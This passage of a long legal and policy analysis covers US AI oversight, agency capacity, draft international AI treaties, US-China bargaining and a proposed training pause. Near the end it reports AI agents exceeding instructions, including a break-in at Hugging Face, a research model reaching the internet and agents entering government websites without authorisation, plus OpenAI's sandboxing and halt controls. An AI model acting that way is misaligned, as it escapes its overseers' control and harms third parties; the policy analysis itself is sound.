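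Some critics think the scheme is too weak, while others think it is compulsory. Both can be right, because informal pressure works only on companies that need something from the US government. OpenAI, which sells to the Pentagon and wants electricity for its data centres, is easier to pressure than Moonshot, which makes Kimi and needs far less from the government.

Discretion can also help companies that already have access to officials. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, notes that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and that one law firm quickly urged companies to approach agencies "proactively" to improve their chances. Heath thinks large developers may prefer this to a comprehensive law if they are confident of their influence. The Center for American Progress worries more about partisan abuse, such as a president secretly giving early access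 to his own party's national committee before an election and refusing it to the other party's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be difficult to detect under an unpublished framework.

### Day 30

The order does not specify what happens if the tests are unfinished after 30 days. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concludes that developers could apparently release their models anyway, though they know they might face legal and financial retaliation. It adds that testers and developers may disagree about how serious a flaw is or how to fix it, and that repairs take time.

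Suppose NSA testers report on day 24 that a model has broken into a simulated power company's network. The developer replies that the simulation left out defences that real power companies use. By day 30 the testers have added those defences and repeated half their attempts. The developer could release the model or agree to wait, or Commerce could send another export letter. The order doesn't assign any official to choose among these options, and the reported framework spreads the review across several offices.

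Other regulators have solved this problem by letting a company proceed if the agency does not act by a set deadline. A company that wants to start testing a new drug on people sends its plans to the Food and Drug Administration and may begin after 30 days unless the agency orders a hold. Companies planning a large merger must also usually wait 30 days, but the antitrust agencies can extend the period by requesting more information.

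Whether AI developers should have to wait for government approval before releasing a model depends partly on the reviewing agency's capacity. If they must wait, an understaffed agency will hold up harmless models, but if they may release a model unless the government objects, the agency will let dangerous ones through before it finishes reviewing them. A compromise would let a named official extend the review once, by perhaps 15 days, after giving written reasons and identifying the test that remains. Congress would have to pass a law to make that extension binding.

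If five developers each released a covered model every four months, the government would have 15 models a year to review. At 30 days each, the reviews would take 450 days, so an average of about 1.2 models would be under review at any time. Companies tend to release models in clusters to keep up with each other, so there might be three or four under review at once. A single expert team couldn't manage that many, even in a year without disputes.

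### Staff and money

The Brennan Center reports that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, and that the White House has proposed cutting another $700 million from the agency's budget. CISA had not had a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. The NSA has avoided steep cuts but lost some of its leaders to political dismissals last year. In the Brennan Center's view, Treasury knows the threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead the government's response to AI.

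The table compares the three US civilian bodies with their nearest counterparts in Britain and the European Union. The figures come from different years between 2023 and 2026, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

| Body | Size | What it can do about a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | About 2,400 staff, down from about 3,400; the proposed cut is roughly a quarter of its budget | Help design the tests and the framework |
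| CAISI | $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in fiscal year 2024 | Test models by agreement |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export bureau | Fewer than 600 staff; about $191 million in fiscal year 2024 and $235 million in 2026 | Require export licences |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff; £100 million in initial funding | Test models by agreement |
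| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff | Demand information, test models, restrict or withdraw them, and fine developers |

In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some individual AI researchers more than $100 million, ten times what Congress had given all of CAISI for a year. CAISI does not have to match such offers, since some researchers will accept much less for public work, but it could not test several models at once if many of its researchers left.

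BIS has more people, but they must enforce controls on everything from machine tools to computer chips. For years it had a single officer abroad to check exports across Southeast Asia and Australia. It could send Anthropic a letter in an afternoon because that takes few staff. A standing licensing system for foreign users would need officers to read the applications and engineers who understand the models.

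The order adds no money to fill these gaps. The Congressional Research Service notes that Treasury did not specifically request funds for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027, and that it is unclear what resources agencies have to develop the benchmarks. Agencies can move staff from other work or borrow them from each other. This may be enough for a few reviews, but CISA's remaining specialists would then have less time for the hospitals and water companies the agency also protects.

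### Technical skill in Britain, legal power in Brussels

Britain gave priority to technical skill when it set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. It recruited researchers from leading AI companies, with salaries of up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service. In 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings. But the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, allow enough time for testing, or delay a release.

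The EU did the reverse. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can require documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the office's staff also promote AI in European industry, coordinate national regulators and write guidance, so only some of them can examine frontier models. Outside experts help, but the office still needs staff who can tell whether the experts are right.

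Even a law that grants clear powers can take effect before regulators and companies are ready. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The law left much of the technical detail to European standards bodies, which missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline. Many member states were also late in naming the authorities that would supervise companies. Firms therefore faced fines for breaking duties whose details were unfinished, and in some countries they had no regulator to consult.

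In November 2025 the Commission therefore proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The National Law Review reported that month that the amendment moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

The official reason for the delay was that the standards were missing, but companies had also lobbied for it, and the Commission wanted to reduce the cost of regulation. Civil rights groups objected that people would have to wait longer for protection because others had failed to do their jobs. A legislature can reduce this risk by including a simpler interim duty in the law that applies if the detailed standards are late. For example, the law could require a company selling hiring software to test it for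 discrimination and keep the results, even before a standards body has agreed on the best test.

### North Carolina's experience

Agencies with limited staff may also choose the parts of a policy that are easiest to carry out. Gaikwad and colleagues studied how this happened in North Carolina. They interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, five before it released an AI roadmap in July 2026 and four afterwards. They also examined 49 AI governance documents from 19 states, including 31 from North Carolina. The researchers used a language model to propose classifications for passages in the documents, checked its output, and judged for themselves whether each provision was binding.

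State agencies already have to keep inventories of their AI systems, monitor them, and notify people whom a system may affect. But the document that requires notice also says that it creates no enforceable right, so a resident who receives no notice cannot rely on it in court. The roadmap recommends ways to raise concerns and correct mistakes, with dates running to December 2027, but it is only advisory. A person refused benefits can still use the ordinary appeal process, but if she doesn't know that AI was involved, she has little reason to question its part in the decision.

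Gaikwad and colleagues call this pattern "visibility-first governance". The governor could order inventories on his own authority, but only the legislature can create new rights to sue, and two relevant bills have been stuck in committee since 2025. Capacity also mattered, because an inventory fits into an existing office's routine, while a complaints process needs new staff with authority to change decisions. One council member said that the people who would carry out the roadmap were overwhelmed, and that the roadmap, unlike the state budget, contains recommendations rather than mandates.

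Nine interviews in one state cannot show how common the pattern is. Council members also have a reason to blame understaffing for what may have been unwillingness to act, and the researchers accept that industry influence and the wish to look active may have contributed. A better test is whether the complaint channels open by the dates in the roadmap and people can use them to change decisions. If so, the inventories will have been a sensible first step. The researchers worry that the roadmap will build public trust before anyone has those protections.

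The study is about a government's own use of AI, but Executive Order 14409 follows a similar sequence. It lets officials see new models before anyone has decided what they must do if one is dangerous, and it also disclaims enforceable rights. North Carolina at least published its documents, so residents can see which protections are missing.

### Hadfield's proposals for new legal infrastructure

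One response to weak agency capacity is to design rules that require less of it. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that lawmakers concentrate on what AI companies may do and neglect the institutions that would write and apply the rules. It proposes three such institutions.

The simplest proposal is a national register of frontier models. Before offering a model in the country, a developer would have to tell the government how much computing power and data it had used, how many parameters the model has, what tests it had run and what risks it knew of. The model would not have to pass any test, and the government would keep the information confidential. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered before buying access to it, much as employers check that a new employee may legally work. This would spread enforcement across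 thousands of companies, and it would apply to foreign developers that want to sell in the country. If a serious danger emerged, the government could suspend the registration, and customers would have to stop using the model.

The New York and Illinois registers will mainly identify companies, but a register of models would need staff who can understand the technical disclosures and spot misleading ones. It would also need software that lets customers check instantly whether a registration is valid, perhaps each time their systems call the model. The suspension power raises the same legal questions as any other shutdown order. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own use should have to check the register.

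Her second proposal is a register of AI agents, systems that can pursue a goal for days and use tools such as email or payment accounts. If an agent orders goods and never pays, the supplier needs to know whom to sue. Each agent would have a public identity linked to a responsible person or company, much as a corporation must name someone to receive legal papers. There could be far more agents than companies, and some might last only minutes, so the register would have to be almost fully automatic. Criminals would also run unregistered agents, so the scheme would work only if banks and online shops refused to deal with any agent not on the register.

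The third proposal, which Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is a **regulatory market**. The government would set the required result, for example that a model must not help terrorists build a biological weapon more than existing tools do. It would then license several private regulators to work out the technical requirements and check that developers meet them. Each developer would choose and pay one of these regulators. Private regulators can offer higher salaries than an agency and replace a useless test without waiting for a new federal rule.

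Developers might choose the most lenient private regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. US regulators had officially recognised these agencies, which still gave top ratings to securities that later collapsed. Hadfield would require private regulators to keep proving to the government that their methods achieve the required results. This is difficult for rare disasters, because years without a biological attack do not prove that the tests work. The government would have to run some of its own tests on models that a private regulator had approved, and withdraw the regulator's licence if it had missed serious problems.

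Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts a role for approved private assessors but insists that the government always be able to act when they fail. That requires a standing team of public testers with secure facilities and access to the models. The team could be smaller than a full licensing agency because it would check only a sample, but its staff would need to be as skilled as the people they supervised.

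## International agreements and how they become binding

A limit on AGI meant to apply everywhere needs an agreement between governments, and then a law in each country that makes companies obey it. Officials have no authority in another country without its consent, so even a well-staffed American agency could not inspect a data centre in Guizhou. A country that stopped development on its own would not gain much time either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

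Many AI rules don't need an international agreement. A German ban on biased hiring software protects German job applicants whatever France does. An international rule is worth the years it takes when conduct abroad can defeat a domestic rule, as it can with training runs, published model weights and chip sales. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* divides domestic from international regulation in roughly this way.

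### The forms an agreement can take

The United States can make an international promise in four ways.

| Form | Who approves it | Binding in international law? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators who vote | Yes | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Executive agreement approved by Congress | The president and both chambers | Yes | 1972 interim limits on Soviet and American missiles |
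| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | The president | Yes | 1981 accords that freed the American hostages in Iran |
| Political commitment | The president | No | 2015 nuclear deal with Iran |

A treaty needs the votes of 67 senators if all 100 vote. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in 1997, but two years later it rejected a complete ban on nuclear tests. An executive agreement that goes through Congress usually needs 60 senators and a majority of the House, so it is not much easier to pass. Its advantage is that a single statute can approve the agreement and impose the duties on companies.

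A president acting alone can agree to less, because a 1961 statute bars presidents from agreeing to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. Lawyers could argue about whether a frontier model is an armament, but a promise to stop the Pentagon's own training runs might well fall under the statute. A political commitment avoids this restriction because it creates no legal obligation, but for the same reason the next president can drop it, as President Trump did with the Iran deal in 2018.

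### From signature to domestic law

Even a ratified treaty may not be law inside the United States. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), which also limited President Bush's power over state courts, arose after the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States must review the convictions of 51 Mexicans because it had violated their right to contact their consulate. The Supreme Court accepted that this ruling bound the United States internationally. But under the treaty, each country only "undertakes to comply" with such rulings. The Supreme Court read this as a promise that Congress or the president would act later, not as an instruction to judges. Because Congress had passed no statute to carry out the promise, the ruling did not bind Texas courts, and Texas executed José Medellín that August.

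A ban on private training runs would almost certainly need an implementing statute, since only Congress can define the crime and fund the inspectors. Passing the statute and issuing rules under it can take years. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. The Senate approved it in April 1997, Congress passed the implementing statute in October 1998, and the Commerce Department issued its rules for companies at the end of 1999. The 1963 treaty against most nuclear tests took effect about two months after it was signed. Governments ran those tests themselves and could simply stop, whereas an AI limit has to cover private companies, as the chemical treaty did.

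Congress can also weaken an agreement when implementing it. The 1998 statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention adds two exceptions that the Convention does not contain. It lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad.

An agreement also cannot override constitutional rights. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court threw out the military convictions of two American women who had killed their husbands on bases in England and Japan. The government relied on agreements with those countries to justify the military trials, but the Court held that the women had a right to a jury. If a ban on publishing AI research violates the First Amendment, a treaty requiring the ban will not make it constitutional.

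Presidents have generally withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, after giving whatever notice the treaty requires. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice and left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. When members of Congress sued President Carter for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in 1979 without deciding who holds the power. Congress passed a law in 2023 to stop a president from leaving NATO unilaterally, but no court has tested it. A statute implementing an AI agreement would be a better safeguard, because it would normally stay in force after a withdrawal until Congress repealed it.

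The European Commission usually negotiates the EU's international agreements, the Council of member governments approves them, and the European Parliament must consent to most important ones. If an agreement covers powers that the member states have kept, each of the 27 normally has to ratify it too. National security is one of those powers, so the EU could not by itself commit a French military data centre to an agreement.

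China's cabinet, the State Council, negotiates treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies the important ones. Neither is likely to object once the Communist Party's leaders have decided. Foreign governments would worry more about whether China complied afterwards. China has no independent court or press to expose violations, so its partners would have to detect them through inspections or spying.

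### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the superintelligence agreement as a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. MIRI expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Hernandez recommends this approach of banning precursors instead of the outcome.

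The draft would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times the draft's limit. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 operations. Anyone planning a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval first.

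To enforce these limits, the draft would require any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. The 16-chip cutoff follows from the training thresholds. In practice an H100 can do about 10^15 training operations a second, so 16 of them would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24. A hobbyist could therefore train small models without monitoring, but a banned training run on undeclared chips would be very slow.

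The table shows what the main parts would require of American law.

| Part of the draft | What it requires | What the United States would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No new model above 10^24 operations; inspectors approve runs above 10^22 | Pass a new statute, since none covers training at home |
| Existing chips | Owners declare larger clusters and move them to monitored sites within 120 days | Pass a reporting law, and pay owners if it takes their chips |
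| New chips | Monitors follow each AI chip from factory to data centre | Extend export law abroad and pass a new statute for domestic sales |
| Inspection | Constant monitoring of declared sites; access to suspected ones within 24 hours | Admit foreign inspectors by statute, with warrants where an owner refuses |
| Research | No work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, and none on better AI chips | Pass a secrecy law like the Atomic Energy Act, which courts might reject |
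| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation, and asylum for foreigners | Amend employment and immigration law |

Other members would also have to change their own laws. China restricts the transfer of data to foreign authorities and has broad rules on state secrets, so it would need to exempt inspectors. The EU's AI Act does not cover military systems and largely exempts research before a model reaches the market, so the EU would need new legislation.

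Some of the draft's provisions would cause trouble with allies. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be present and consent in writing before anyone trains a model using more than 10^22 operations. A university in Toulouse would need a Chinese official's permission for a training run that 16 chips could finish in a few weeks. The draft justifies this concentration of power on the grounds that no agreement can work without those two countries and that fewer decision-makers can react faster.

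The inspection clause has a more serious flaw, because it would let either the United States or China veto an inspection of its own territory. The two countries would be the only initial members of the agreement's Executive Council, which must approve each inspection of a suspected site by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it within 12 hours, although no government has ever requested one. The draft partly makes up for the veto by protecting each country's satellites and other intelligence-gathering, and by giving both countries everything that the agreement's technical staff learn, but satellites cannot show what a chip is computing.

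Adjusting the limits would also raise a legal problem in the United States. The head of the technical staff could lower a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the Executive Council would have to agree. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It) calls the limits guesses and suggests that such details might be kept outside the treaty, as inspection arrangements are under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That would make them easier to update, but American companies might not have to obey the updates. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit refused to enforce a decision that members of the Montreal Protocol had made after ratification, partly because it doubted that an international body could make American law. Congress could solve this by requiring a US agency to adopt each change as a domestic rule within a few days.

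Under the draft, members would first use diplomacy, export bans and sanctions against countries that break the rules or refuse to join. If those failed, members could act to disrupt the AI project. A cyberattack or air strike on a data centre would be hard to justify under the UN Charter, which allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Self-defence requires an armed attack, and training a model is not one as lawyers usually understand the term. But the Council could authorise the action if the United States and China agreed on enforcement and the other veto holders, Russia, Britain and France, did not object.

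Taiwan needs special treatment because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and China does not recognize it as a state. The draft adapts the arrangement used for nuclear inspections there. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it follows the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

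### Less drastic models

Other proposals would regulate frontier development without stopping it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause a project if the risk was unacceptable.

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify, report and audit. Any of the legal forms above could include such constraints. Two presidents could immediately promise to exchange whatever audit results their governments hold, but a promise that every American developer will admit an auditor would need a statute, because only Illinois has made audits compulsory.

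### What earlier international bodies were able to do

Proposals for governing AI often cite three existing organisations: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, and CERN, the European physics laboratory.

| Body | What states gave it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspection of declared nuclear material, and a right to report violations to the Security Council | Under four years from President Eisenhower's proposal (1953) to its founding (1957); full inspections began only in the 1970s |
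| Chemical weapons body | Inspection of factories and supervised destruction of stockpiles | About 12 years of serious talks, then over four more until the treaty took effect in 1997 |
| CERN | Money, a site and a research programme | About four years (1950 to 1954) |

The IAEA is the closest precedent for chip monitoring, because weapons-grade uranium and large numbers of AI chips both come from a few specialised factories and inspectors can count them. The agency already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, according to the MIRI draft. Unlike uranium stockpiles, however, existing chips become more useful for training as algorithms improve. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of about 1.1 x 10^23 operations two years from now could match a run of 10^24 today. The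 draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, and the IAEA offers no precedent for restricting research.

The IAEA also offered countries access to civilian nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons. The draft copies this bargain by letting members keep and buy monitored AI chips while denying them to everyone else. Its offer is weaker than the IAEA's, because members would have to give up the most profitable models.

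Chemical companies had less to lose, and they accepted inspections partly because poison gas was a tiny part of their business and most armies had concluded that it was not very useful. The Convention's members have since destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, so even a nearly universal treaty with inspectors did not stop a government determined to cheat.

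CERN's members share an expensive machine and publish what they find. CERN never had to restrict anyone, and the United States was free to build rival accelerators. A "CERN for AI" could give smaller countries access to frontier research, but if it published its methods, it would help every competitor. A joint laboratory would limit AGI development only if its members also agreed to ban the work elsewhere.

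### Whether countries could check on each other

The draft says that sites with 100,000 H100s are easy to identify by their buildings and power use, and that intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000. It says detection is uncertain at 1,000 and likely to be very difficult below 100. Inspectors would have to find smaller clusters through sales records, interviews and informants. A government that wanted to hide a few hundred chips probably could. Whether those chips could train anything dangerous depends on how well the limits on research work.

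At a declared site, inspectors must also distinguish training from ordinary use of an existing model. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than ordinary use does, so connecting them with slow network cables would make a large training run impractical while still allowing a chatbot to answer questions. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results.

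Opinions differ on how much new technology verification requires. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) concludes that countries could verify some agreements with existing hardware and others after one to two years of focused research. The MIRI draft estimates that secure monitoring devices inside chips will take another two to five years, and would have inspectors work on site until then. Neither estimate rules out an early agreement, but one that relied on inspectors in data centres at first would be much more intrusive.

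Research is the hardest part to check. The draft estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and notice if they changed jobs. A small team with a new idea and ordinary computers could escape detection. An AI agreement might begin with large training runs and leave most research alone, just as the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions, but it would then last only until algorithms improved.

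### The argument from rivalry

Many people think that the United States and China are too competitive to make such agreements. *The Selfish Moratorium* quotes a common version of this argument from the American Enterprise Institute, that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) supports part of the argument with a formal model. In the model, if the two countries choose only once, cooperation gives the most economic growth, but both countries sabotage each other because each does better that way.

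The result depends on how dangerous the governments think the race is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose winning is worth 100 to either country, a catastrophe is worth −1,000 to both, and *q* is the chance that the race causes one. If two equal rivals race, each expects 50 − 1,000*q*. If both stop, each gets 0. A country that secretly continues after the other stops expects 100 − 1,000*q*.

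| Chance of catastrophe | What each country prefers |
|---|---|
| Below 5 per cent | Racing to a joint halt |
| 5 to 10 per cent | A joint halt to a race, but secretly continuing to either |
| Above 10 per cent | A joint halt to everything else, if it trusts the other to stop |

Inspection matters most in the middle range. At 7 per cent, cheating is worth 30. If discovery ends the secret project and brings sanctions worth a loss of 20, cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have more than a 60 per cent chance of finding it. Above 10 per cent neither side wants to cheat, but a country that expects its rival to race will still race, since it would suffer the catastrophe anyway. Inspection then helps by reassuring each country that its rival is not racing.

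*The Selfish Moratorium* describes a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues that similarly concludes that a moratorium serves a country's own interest under certain conditions. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and call mutual restraint the rational choice for both countries. Restraint is rational for both only if both governments see the danger as large. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent will rationally race, even with better inspections.

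The size of a country's lead also affects whether it would rather race or stop. When the Chinese company DeepSeek matched a leading American model in January 2025, many Americans called for a greater effort to win, but the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) argued in a commentary that closely matched rivals gain from a truce. This fits the invented numbers, under which a country with a 90 per cent chance of winning would rather race until the risk reached 9 per cent, while a country evenly matched with its rival would race only until the risk reached 5 per cent.

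Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, adds that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to press for limits on both countries by threatening to restrict trade. The president can no longer use emergency powers to impose tariffs, but he can still tighten export controls on chips. The MIRI draft sets the same limits for both countries and acknowledges that the United States would lose its lead. That should make China more likely to accept the draft and the Senate much less likely to approve it.

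### Diplomacy in late 2026

China and the United States have started to talk about AI but have not agreed to any limits on it. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new channels were important.

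ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' separate statements. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue". The American name reflects President Trump's dislike of the term "AI" and does not mean that the talks are about superintelligence in MIRI's sense. The statements can use different terms because they are political commitments, whereas a treaty would need one agreed term.

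On 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported a further understanding from a meeting in Shenzhen that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own. Neither government has explained how this would work. The understanding would not affect the training of civilian models.

Unofficial contacts have lasted longer. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes twelve rounds of talks since 2019 between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. The talks continued through changes of president, whereas official climate cooperation shrank when leaders withdrew their support. Scholars can work out inspection methods before officials need them, although they cannot make commitments on a government's behalf.

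The United Nations is moving slowly. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can impose rules, and both exclude military uses. Xi Jinping called for a global system of AI governance in July 2026, according to *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, but the American government prefers lighter regulation. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* says the Trump administration has attacked international efforts on bias and privacy, but some work has survived on cybersecurity and alignment, where the administration sees a risk of catastrophe.

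Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, call for urgent legal work. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become possible only in a crisis. Both can be right, because governments in a crisis tend to use whatever text is ready. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the IAEA's members adopted a convention that September requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. It took effect a month later.

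A similar duty to report AI incidents would be a modest next step for the new channel between the United States and China. The president could probably agree to it without the Senate, as President Nixon did in 1971 when the United States and the Soviet Union promised to warn each other of nuclear accidents. That agreement covered the governments' own weapons, but an AI agreement would depend on reports from developers. No federal law requires developers to report incidents to the federal government, and the laws in California, New York and Illinois direct reports to state offices. Congress would have to ensure that the federal government learned of a runaway model before the United States could reliably warn China about it.

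## A worked assessment: ordering a pause in frontier AI development

An agreement with China could take years, but a government might want to stop frontier training at home next month. Suppose a campaign group proposes a six-month halt to training more capable models in the United States. The proposal is clear enough for a petition, but not specific enough for an official to sign as an order. The table adds the details a lawyer would ask for.

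| Question | Answer for the six-month halt |
|---|---|
| Who acts? | The developers, a judge, the president or Congress, depending on the route |
| Under what power? | None for a company's own decision; state consumer or nuisance law for a judge; export or emergency law for the president; the power over interstate commerce for Congress |
| Against whom? | Developers that train in the United States, American developers that train abroad, and the cloud companies that rent them chips |
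| On what trigger? | Training that takes a model above 10^25 operations, or adds more than 1 per cent to a model already above that |
| On what evidence? | Tests and incident reports showing a substantial risk that developers cannot contain their next models |
| With what remedy? | Training stops, but companies can keep selling existing models |
| For how long? | 182 days |
| Who reviews it? | A federal district court, with a first hearing within five days |
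| Who pays? | Developers bear their own losses; Congress funds inspectors |
| What if the company refuses? | A daily fine tied to revenue, and a court order |
| What about open-weight models? | Nobody may publish weights trained in breach of the halt; copies already public stay in use |
| What about foreign developers? | The halt covers their American data centres but not their training elsewhere |

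The 1 per cent allowance for further training lets a company fix a security flaw in a model already on sale. Without a limit, developers could spend the six months making their current models much stronger. The fine depends on revenue because a flat one would be too small. A fine of $1 million a day would total $182 million over the full 182 days. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much every 32 hours.

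Developers might lose less than they claim, because chips that train models can also serve customers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. But a developer could use the spare chips for thousands of small experiments below the threshold, so research would continue at a slower pace.

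### OpenAI's two pauses

A company can stop training without anyone's permission, and OpenAI did so twice in 2026. The first pause followed its models' break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for jobs that could run code or reach the internet. It also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while engineers strengthened sandboxes and extended monitoring. OpenAI was also cautious because of early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have a critical level of hacking ability. When OpenAI described the pause on 18 August, it was running smaller training jobs, but its largest planned run was still on hold.

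OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, this time suspending both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 28 September it also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar".

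The second pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the safeguards now in place. Frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

OpenAI made all these decisions itself, and no outside body had to agree that the new safeguards were good enough before training restarted. OpenAI also expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a critical alert is false. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, but no American law yet requires it.

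The pauses show that a large developer can stop its most advanced training and use the time for specific engineering work. They are weaker evidence that it would stop for the proposed six months, because together they lasted about 25 days and neither stopped all of OpenAI's training.

They also did not bind anyone else. In August Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Shareholders would struggle to force a restart, because OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the public interest alongside profit. Competition puts more pressure on developers than shareholders do. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes a July statement in which senior staff at several developers acknowledged "intense competitive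 pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

### Rivals that agree to stop together

If every developer stopped at once, none would fall behind the others. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued all four companies in federal court, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The subscribers argued that an agreement to slow down would make their subscriptions less valuable.

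Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering the reasons for them. They assess most others under the **rule of reason**, which compares an agreement's harms and benefits to competition. A promise by four rivals not to train better models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, although a judge might apply the rule of reason to something so unusual.

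Even then, a safety benefit might not count. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is bad for the public. AI developers who say that racing is dangerous make much the same argument. They could more easily defend a common test for whether a sandbox is secure, since each company could still compete to build the best model.

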